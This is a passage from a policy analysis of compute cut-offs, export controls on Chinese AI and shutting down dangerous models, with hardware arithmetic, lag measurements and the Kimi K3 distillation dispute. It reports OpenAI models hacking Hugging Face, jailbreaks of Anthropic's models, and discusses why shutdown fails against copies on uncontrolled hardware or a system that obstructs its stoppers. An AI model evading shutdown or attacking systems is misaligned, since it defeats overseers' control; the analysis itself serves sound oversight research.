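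In response to people who think the danger is close, Huang said that China already had enough compute to train a model like Mythos and could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has plenty of electricity. Patel replied that there is no single threshold, because any extra compute helps and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

### The critics' interests

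Nvidia stood to gain a great deal if Huang won the argument. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reports his estimate that the Chinese AI chip market could be worth $50 billion by 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China had by then fallen from $5.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Huang owned about 3.61 per cent of the company, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). His stake was worth roughly $144 billion at the company's value of $4 trillion. When he resigned on 12 November 2026, the critics lost an advocate with close ties to President Trump.

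Castro's employer, ITIF, takes money from the chip industry. Its *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association among those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. But the list also includes Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on China. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Nvidia, Qualcomm and ASML as donors, and CSIS has published both sides of the debate. Companies lobby for restrictions too. The Internet Governance Project, citing Reuters, names the memory chipmaker Micron as a driving force behind the Match bill, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

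### A single developer

Only part of this argument applies to cutting off one company. A developer has no protected home market in which a substitute for Nvidia could grow, and losing its orders would hardly weaken Nvidia. The nearest precedent is Huawei, which lost access to American technology in 2019. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) argues that Huawei is more innovative now than it was before. But Huawei had its government's support, which an American developer at odds with Washington would lack.

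The point about spent leverage carries over better. Farrell and Newman remark in a footnote that companies, like states, may try to leave a network when the drawbacks of state control outweigh the network's benefits. They do not discuss AI developers, so the rest of this argument is inference. A developer that fears a cut-off could divide its work among several cloud providers. Anthropic could do this more easily because it uses three kinds of chip, but dividing the work would not help against an order that binds every provider. A developer could also build its own data centres to avoid relying on a cloud provider, but it would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for new chips. Or it could move abroad, perhaps to a country with a sovereign AI project and spare data centres. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a related point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop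 Rogue AI* (2026), where he says that American law does not govern foreign systems. But he worries that American developers would fall behind, and does not predict that they would leave.

It would be much quicker and cheaper for the developer to disclose less. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 shows why a developer might be tempted to do so. When Anthropic released one of them, Fable 5, it said openly that the model's safeguards were imperfect. It expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak, or way of getting round the safeguards, that worked very broadly, according to its statement in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak, and the government learned of their report. The order followed on 12 June, according to an Anthropic post quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*.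 Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra safeguard.

Other developers could conclude that outside testing is risky, because a tester's report may become the grounds for an order. They might give researchers less access, publish fewer bad results, or avoid tests that could go badly. None of these sources reports that a developer has done so. A compute cut-off would probably strengthen the incentive, because it would restrict more than the June order, which did not affect Anthropic's chips or its other models.

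OpenAI's own disclosure of the Hugging Face hack in July supports the same argument, since the AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. Thierer fears a somewhat different effect, "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better.

The disclosure problem is worst for careful developers. A company that tests thoroughly will find more faults than one that barely tests, even if its own model is safer. Mandatory incident reports, such as those in the Kill Switch Act, would make known problems harder to hide, but they would not reveal faults the developer never looked for. The outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act could look for those faults if they had enough access to the model.

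### Predictions

If the critics are right, the following should happen:

- Chinese buyers switch to domestic chips and stay with them after Washington relaxes a restriction. A rush back to Nvidia would count against the captive-market argument.
- Chinese chipmakers improve faster than they would have without the controls. This is hard to establish, because Beijing was already subsidising them heavily.
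- American suppliers lose ground in research to foreign competitors. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looks for such harm in the research spending, patent filings and earnings calls of 30 American and allied chip companies.
- Each new restriction has less effect than the one before, as the target comes to depend less on the supplier.
- Restricted developers need fewer operations to reach a given ability, and their lag grows more slowly than the gap in chips would suggest.
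- Chinese models run best on Chinese chips, and customers in other countries, including American allies, begin to buy both.
- After a cut-off or a serious threat of one, developers spread their work over more providers and countries, publish fewer unfavourable test results and give outside researchers less access.

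## Can a cut-off stop a model that already exists?

Most of these predictions are about a developer's supply of chips over months or years. An official who has just learned that a finished model is dangerous has a more urgent problem. The official may want to prevent the developer from training a more capable successor, limit how widely the model runs, or stop every copy of it. Control over compute helps most with preventing a successor, because training takes so many chips. It helps somewhat with limiting use, but very little with stopping every copy, because a single copy runs on hardware that a medium-sized company could buy.

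### The hardware behind one copy

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's announcement, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they fill 1.4 terabytes:

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each piece of text. But different pieces of text use different weights, so the chips have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200, which the US government now lets approved Chinese customers buy, has 141 gigabytes of this memory. Ten H200s have 1,410 gigabytes, which in theory is just enough to hold K3's weights.

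The real files are a little larger, partly because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor to each small block of weights. The copy of Moonshot AI's model on Hugging Face has 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. That is roughly 1.6 terabytes, which would need twelve H200s to hold it. Servers usually contain eight chips, so the model would need two servers. Together they have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 600 gigabytes for the intermediate results of conversations.

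Newer chips have more memory, so a model can run on fewer of them. *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide for vLLM, a widely used program that runs models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more for efficiency.

Frontier developers seldom publish how many chips they trained a model on, but the training run of 10²⁶ operations worked out earlier gives an idea of the scale. It would use 30,000 chips, each about as fast as an H200, for a little over three months. That is nearly 1,900 times as many chips as the two servers contain. If an authority took away 99 per cent of the 30,000 chips, the same training run would take about 27 years on the remaining 300, but the developer could still run 18 copies of a model as large as K3. To stop the last copy, the authority would have to take away more than 99.9 per cent.

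### Preventing a successor

The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that Moonshot is already discussing a much larger next model, Kimi K4. Although K3's success brought the company money and customers, training K4 would still require more of the advanced Nvidia chips that fall under US export controls.

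A cut-off still gives only incomplete control over the next model. Moonshot says its new design and training methods make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, at turning compute into ability. If that is right, a developer that made the same improvement while losing 60 per cent of its chips would have as much effective compute as before.

The finished model can also help build its successor. According to Moonshot, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let a developer do more training on the same hardware. If an authority cut off new chips but let the developer keep using its finished model, the developer would therefore still have one way to make up for the lost chips.

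Not everyone who wants a more dangerous model has to train one from scratch. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The modified model is in a sense new, and worse from the authority's point of view, but making it takes far fewer than 30,000 chips.

### Limiting how widely a model runs

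One copy of a model can work on many requests at once. vLLM's guide includes a layout with sixteen Nvidia GB200 chips, benchmarked with up to 56 simultaneous requests from AI agents. At that rate, a million simultaneous requests would take about 286,000 chips. Short chat messages need less work than agents' tasks, so a chat service could manage with fewer chips, but a popular one still needs a great many.

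Moonshot ran into this limit almost at once. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reports that the company announced K3 on 16 July and stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot said in a statement covered by TechNode (2026) that requests in the 48 hours after the launch had far exceeded its projections and brought its machines close to capacity. It reserved all available compute for existing subscribers. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) says Moonshot planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it obtained more computing power.

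The pause is only a rough guide to what a cut-off would do, because nobody had taken any chips away from Moonshot. It does show that a company with money and eager customers still can't expand a service without machines to run it on. It also shows that the effect of a shortage can be mild, since Moonshot stopped growing for a while but existing K3 users kept using the model.

The limit also applied only to Moonshot's own service. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the weights became public on 26 July, after which other companies could run K3 on their own chips. Moonshot also released some of the software it uses to run models efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says publishing the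 weights makes commercial sense because it lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

Chan thinks that limited compute makes open weights more attractive to Chinese developers, though it does not fully explain their choice. This is a problem for supporters of cut-offs, because a developer that expects to lose its chips has an extra reason to publish its weights while it still can. Once the weights are published, no later measure against that developer can stop the model.

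A limit on use would help against harms that grow with the number of copies of the model, such as automated hacking, but it would do little about a user who needs only a few answers, for instance on how to make a weapon.

### Stopping every copy

The time to stop every copy of an open-weight model is before its weights are published. For K3, that left ten days between the announcement and the release. US officials reacted within that time. Uren reports that the White House's science office accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (training its model on the outputs of American ones), and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said, shortly before 24 July, that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Moonshot published the weights two days after Uren's article appeared.

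The model's 1.6 terabytes of files take about three and a half hours to download over a connection of one gigabit per second, and they fit on a portable drive. Cutting off Moonshot would not affect copies already downloaded. To stop the model, an authority would have to find everyone who had both downloaded the files and had a couple of suitable servers.

The case for cut-offs relies on a few large suppliers, but they could do much less to stop a model that already exists. Even if the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute all refused to run K3, the remaining compute could run a huge number of copies. It also wouldn't be enough for Nvidia to stop selling chips, since vLLM's guide also covers AMD's chips and links to a version of K3 for Huawei's.

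Checks on large cloud customers would miss most of these copies too. Sixteen chips would have to run for about 500 years to use as many chip-hours as the 10²⁶-operation training run. A threshold low enough to catch someone running one copy of K3 would also catch a vast number of universities and small companies.

A cut-off is more likely to work if the developer has kept the weights private. The copies then run in data centres that the developer or its cloud partners control, and their staff know which machines to stop, though there may be many. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Since the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI has been working towards shutdown procedures that could start without waiting for a person in severe cases. These would cover only machines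 that OpenAI can control, not a stolen copy or one that a customer runs elsewhere under licence.

### Cutting the electricity

If a data centre's operator refuses to switch off its machines, a government might try to cut the power from outside. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly and lawfully.

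They place the measure at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Step | Response | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | Developer or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | Some accounts are missing from the records |
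| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines that the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and colocation operators | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
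| 6 | Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses compute outside US jurisdiction |

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, rather than a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside in such an emergency. In their example, a developer licenses a private model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation centre, a building where companies rent space, power and network connections for their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted system or the machines. The developer therefore cannot shut down the model at step 3, even if it wants to help.

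Such a small case matters because, as Colgan and colleagues note, the sites that could run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. The memory calculation for K3 supports this. Satellite images can reveal a training site with tens of thousands of chips, but not two servers in a rented room.

Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop", partly for legal reasons. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules did not foresee a need to disconnect an industrial site urgently because its computers were harming people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually win a court order under existing law,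 but not necessarily in time. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

Backup power is the main physical obstacle. Data centres have their own generators to keep running through a power failure, and these will also work if a government cuts the power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. C3 News Mag's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* describes such an event near Washington, where a standard safety mechanism that protects equipment from voltage fluctuations switched 60 data centres to on-site generators at once. The sudden drop in demand left the grid with a surge of excess electricity. Abruptly disconnecting large sites could therefore cause problems for everyone else on the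 grid without stopping the computers.

The US government has emergency powers over electricity, but it uses them to keep power flowing. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that during the heat waves of July 2026, the Energy Department let grid operators direct large users, including data centres, to switch to their own generators. These orders are meant to let data centres keep running without overloading the grid. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the country has 35 gigawatts of idle backup generators, according to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*.

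An authority could also order the operator to turn off the generators, or stop fuel deliveries and wait. But an operator willing to obey such an order could switch off the computers instead. If the operator refused, officials would again need a court order and perhaps the police, and once the police are inside the building there is little reason to cut grid power. A capable AI system might also obstruct the people trying to stop it, and Colgan and colleagues think a power cut is unlikely to work against one that can move to other machines faster than officials can act.

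### Rented and owned compute

A developer that rents its machines from a cloud company is much easier to cut off than one that owns them, because officials only have to persuade or compel the provider.

The same developer can also recover fastest, by moving its saved weights to another provider. Few providers have enough chips for a large training run, so an authority could reach all of them with a handful of orders. But any provider with two spare servers can run a finished model of K3's size, so an order would have to reach hundreds of small companies, some of them abroad.

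The operator of a colocation centre controls the doors, the power and the cables, but generally not the software on its customers' machines. It can cut off a customer's equipment without being able to tell what the customer was running. A developer that owns its buildings has no outside operator that could cut it off in this way.

Some owners also have their own power stations. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a data centre that runs on power from a gas plant and belongs to xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Ordering the local utility to cut off power would achieve little there. A government that depends on a model may also be very slow to switch it off. When the gas turbines became the subject of a lawsuit, the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security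 and disclosed that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

One disadvantage of owning the chips is that a developer can't move 30,000 of them elsewhere if a government manages to close the site, and replacing them could take months or years. A developer that rents chips would lose access sooner but would have no hardware to replace.

### What happens to other customers

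A developer that loses part of its compute has to decide whom to stop serving. Moonshot kept its existing subscribers and turned new ones away, which is a reasonable way to treat customers but doesn't take into account how dangerous they are. Suppose a developer runs its service on 100,000 chips and loses half of them. A criminal group with fifty agents working at once would need about sixteen chips, or 0.03 per cent of the remaining 50,000. Unless the developer can identify the group's accounts, nearly all of the loss will fall on ordinary customers. If it can, it can suspend those accounts without giving up any chips.

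A cut-off limited to one developer need not affect a cloud company's other customers, unless their own products depend on that developer's model. But closing a whole data center means every company with machines there loses the use of them, even if it has nothing to do with AI, and a hospital or utility may need time to move its work to another site.

Some customers may need a model most urgently during the incident that leads to a cut-off. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards hindered the work, Uren reports, because the developers could not tell whether the attack commands came from an attacker or from someone investigating one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. Agents using it reviewed more than 17,000 recorded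 events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. A cut-off against Z.ai would not have interrupted them, but a company relying on a hosted model could have lost access halfway through its investigation.

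## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

A cut-off mainly hinders a developer's next model, so its value depends on how long a shortage of chips delays that model. Four years of US chip controls on China give some idea of the delay. In government tests during 2026, leading Chinese models mostly did about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier. The controls probably account for part of that lag, but nobody can say how much. Chinese developers also have smaller staffs than their American rivals, and they have found several ways around the shortage.

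### From missing chips to lost months

Suppose a developer has a fraction f of the compute it would need to match a rival's newest model. Its effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows by a factor g every year. After d years the developer has f × gᵈ of what it needed at the start, and it meets that requirement when the product reaches 1. Solving for d gives the delay in years, where ln is the natural logarithm:

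d = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

As an illustration, if g is 4.5, a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs waits 2.30 ÷ 1.50 years, or about a year and a half. A developer with half of what it needs waits 0.69 ÷ 1.50 years, or about five and a half months. Taking away nine-tenths of a developer's compute delays it only a little over three times as long as taking away half.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a chip shortage delays an ability rather than preventing it. As chips and methods improve, the cost of reaching a given performance falls, which the paper calls the access effect. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders do more with their money, which is the performance effect. As a result, followers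 keep gaining abilities that only the leaders had, while the leaders develop new ones.

Their older figures also give a rough range for g. Better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Moonshot's claimed improvement between Kimi K2 and K3, released a year apart, is also 2.5-fold. A developer that cannot add chips would have only this gain, a g of about 2.5. One that also quadruples its hardware every year, as the largest training runs did for a decade, would have a g of about 10.

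| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay with half the compute | Delay with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (better methods only) | 9 months | 30 months |
| 4.5 (illustration) | 5.5 months | 18 months |
| 10 (better methods and four times the hardware) | 3.6 months | 12 months |

Refusing a developer new chips lowers both f and g, and makes its lag grow. Suppose a Chinese developer starts with half its rival's effective compute, and its own compute triples every year while the rival's grows 4.5-fold. After two years, the Chinese developer has 22 per cent of its rival's compute, and its lag has grown from five and a half months to a year.

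In the formula, ability depends only on effective compute, which leaves out several ways a developer can make up for a shortage of chips. The developer can train for longer. With half the chips, a three-month run takes six months, which is quicker than waiting five and a half months for better methods and then training. With a tenth of the chips, the run would take two and a half years, so waiting makes more sense. A developer can also copy from a rival's model or start from weights that someone else has published.

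Other omitted factors put the follower at a disadvantage. Pilz and colleagues assume at first that everyone learns of better methods at the same time, then point out that leading developers have become reluctant to publish theirs. Developers also need compute to find better methods. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese researchers are less free to try new ideas because they are short of compute.

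### Measured lags

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience in security. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to compromise and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each model, it then looked for the American model that had done equally well and counted the months between the two releases.

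This method put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The test did not directly compare Chinese models with American ones, but both of the open models in the 2026 test, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. The result covers only hacking. The gap could also widen, because two American models released in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. Open models matched a February model in June, but they may not match the April models by August.

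The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the American counterpart of AISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had roughly twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

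On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. This is partly because some popular tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. On each mathematics test, DeepSeek scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. Another test, which involves rewriting software tools in a different programming language, is unpublished, so no developer could have trained its model on the answers. DeepSeek scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

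| Tester | Chinese model | What was tested | American model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
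| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The figures for GLM-5.2 in the last two rows come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI may be biased toward finding a lag, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. But its hacking result for GLM-5.2 agrees with the British one.

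There is no official estimate of how many months Kimi K3 lags behind the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a small set of hacking tests. In one, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In another test, a 32-step attack on a network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it can already take over a small, badly defended network without human help.

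Some observers think China has nearly caught up. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), puts the gap at 3 per cent on LiveBench, a public benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best model scores 81.1 and Anthropic's scores 83.4. A gap in points is hard to convert into months, though, and it shrinks on any test where the leading models are near the maximum score. Qian points to a broader index from Epoch AI on which China is nowhere close to catching up. By late November, commentators were again describing a wider gap. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a lag of up to nine months.

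### The gap in compute

These lags are shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold before the H200 decision. If Chinese developers had owned as many chips as their rivals, but only uncontrolled ones, f would have been 1/23.6, and with g = 4.5 the lag would have been a little over two years. With the 3.54-fold gap after the decision, the lag would be about ten months.

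National shares of compute support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power. That would leave China with at most 19 per cent, about a quarter of the American share, which implies a lag of at least ten months. The calculation is crude, since the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing and Chinese developers rent some of the machines that American companies own. A higher g would also bring the calculated lag closer to the measured lags, to about seven months at g = 10.

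The critics of cut-offs predicted that a restricted developer's lag would grow more slowly than the gap in chips, and so far they seem to be right. The gap in chips may still widen. David Feith writes for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He thinks compute will probably decide the rivalry, and he credits the controls with keeping China behind.

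### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that what held it back was the ban on advanced chips. The remark is more believable because it is unlikely to have helped him, since officials in Washington could take it as proof that the ban was working.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites Wang Qi, an executive in Tencent's cloud business, who suggested that a shortage of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by limiting inference or making it more expensive. DeepSeek restricted outside programs' access to its models after its R1 model became popular in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve everyone.

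More specific accounts appeared in November 2026, after the United States began requiring licences for large-scale rental of compute abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried in The Business Times, cites people familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and, where it can, rents most of its training compute from foreign providers. If it lost all of that compute, it would expect to need twelve months or longer, and the capacity available in China could not make up the difference. One person thought Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could push it into 2027.

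Moonshot's forecast is a rough check on the formula. At g = 4.5, the formula predicts a six-month delay for a developer that loses a little over half its compute, which is a plausible loss for a company that prefers to rent abroad. But these are anonymous estimates of what might happen, and Moonshot has already begun looking for more machines to rent in Europe.

These companies are also losing access to the answers of American models, which they use to train their own. American developers have become better at blocking this practice, known as distillation, and according to Reuters' sources this has already slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguishes the effects of losing chips and losing distillation in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Restrictions on renting chips should mainly delay new flagships,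 because pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities, needs a huge amount of compute. Blocking distillation should have an earlier effect, delaying the smaller updates between flagships, because a stronger model's answers are very helpful in post-training, which refines what a model can do with particular tasks.

### Chipmaking, models and market share

Whether the controls have worked also depends on what one expects them to do. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, divides the question into three in a July 2025 article for AI Frontiers.

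Miller finds the largest effect on chipmaking. Without access to the best manufacturing equipment, China remained a marginal producer of AI chips, and Chinese companies still wanted to buy American ones. He finds hardly any effect on models, since benchmark scores showed no significant gap between Chinese and American systems. He also finds that the controls limited China's share of the market for AI infrastructure abroad. Huawei could not make enough chips to sell them widely, so data centres outside China run almost entirely on Western ones. The only exception Miller knew of was a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted its announcement.

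His verdict on models has held up less well than the other two. It relied on published scores, and a year later DeepSeek V4 did worse on CAISI's own tests than its published scores suggested. But he also saw that the controls might limit how many people can use a Chinese model more than how good the model is. Moonshot turned away new subscribers within days of launching K3, which fits that expectation.

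Miller cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may have been sitting unused, which does not fit a simple story of shortage. State-owned companies had bought many of the chips and ran their data centres badly. He wonders whether the controls made this worse by convincing Chinese leaders that AI chips were so important that every state company should own some, but he considers the evidence weak. If idle chips were that common, China's national total is a poor measure of what DeepSeek or Moonshot could use.

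### The dispute over Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 challenged the view that the controls were holding Chinese developers back. About a week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that these developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". In a blind test, developers preferred K3, made by the roughly 300-employee company Moonshot, to every leading American model for designing web pages and similar work, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", thought K3 had disproved the usual view that Chinese models trail by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

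Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that the export controls and the enormous American investments in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines ability. She says that scarcity forced Moonshot to invent better methods, and that a small team with good judgement can train a frontier model on much less compute "even if it can't afford to serve one" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*).

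K3 was very good but still behind the leading American models. Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it announced the model, as MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and former government adviser, thought K3 matched the best public models from the first quarter of 2026 in programming work. That would put it roughly four to six months behind, about the same as GLM-5.2. As an OpenAI employee, Ball has an interest in saying that K3 lags, but the government tests of its hacking skills do not suggest a shorter lag.

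The White House had another explanation. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026)). He said Moonshot had built an internal system that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said it had bought servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and had used more of these chips in Thailand.

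Kratsios published no evidence for any of this, but others had offered some. Ynet's *Anthropic claims Chinese firms copied Claude model used by Pentagon* reports that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using 24,000 fake accounts to send more than 16 million queries to its Claude models, and attributed more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot. After K3 came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3 therefore probably learned from text that Claude had written, but that text may not have come from Fable, and Moonshot may not have collected it on purpose, since a lot of Claude's writing is on the internet.

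Moonshot denied the charge. On 21 July, the day before Kratsios's statement, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's business with corporate customers, said K3's gains came from the company's own changes to the model's architecture and training, and named three. The most important for compute is a new way of adjusting the weights during training. He said it gets as much from a given amount of data as older methods would from twice as much, and so halves the cost. The second is a cheaper way of handling very long texts, and the third improves how information passes between the model's layers.

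Several American researchers also doubted that distillation could explain K3. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that nobody can generate that much data, train a model on it and release the result in two weeks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI added that copying answers is no longer enough to build a model of this class. Developers need reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked, and this takes a great deal of compute. Both spoke to TechCrunch, whose findings appear in Dir.bg's *Разследване*.

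Hancock's argument is a little weaker than it looks. Anthropic first released Fable 5 before the government's order of 12 June, so 1 July was only the date of its return. Moonshot could also have pretrained K3 months earlier and used Fable's answers only to refine it at the end. The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, but Fable or older Claude models could still have helped. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also left room for some distillation when he said the results seem impossible to explain "through distillation alone".

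The later reports from Reuters make a complete denial hard to believe. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with Moonshot said in November that the company had started to distil Google's and Meta's models because it was getting harder to extract data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If Moonshot had gained nothing from distillation, it would not have looked for new models to distil, and better safeguards would not have slowed it down. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's poor hacking results. One possible reason is that American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so a developer copying from them would get few good examples.

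Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agrees that a talented team made up for much of Moonshot's chip shortage, but adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. If Moonshot trained K3 on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, the model is weaker evidence of what a developer can do without them.

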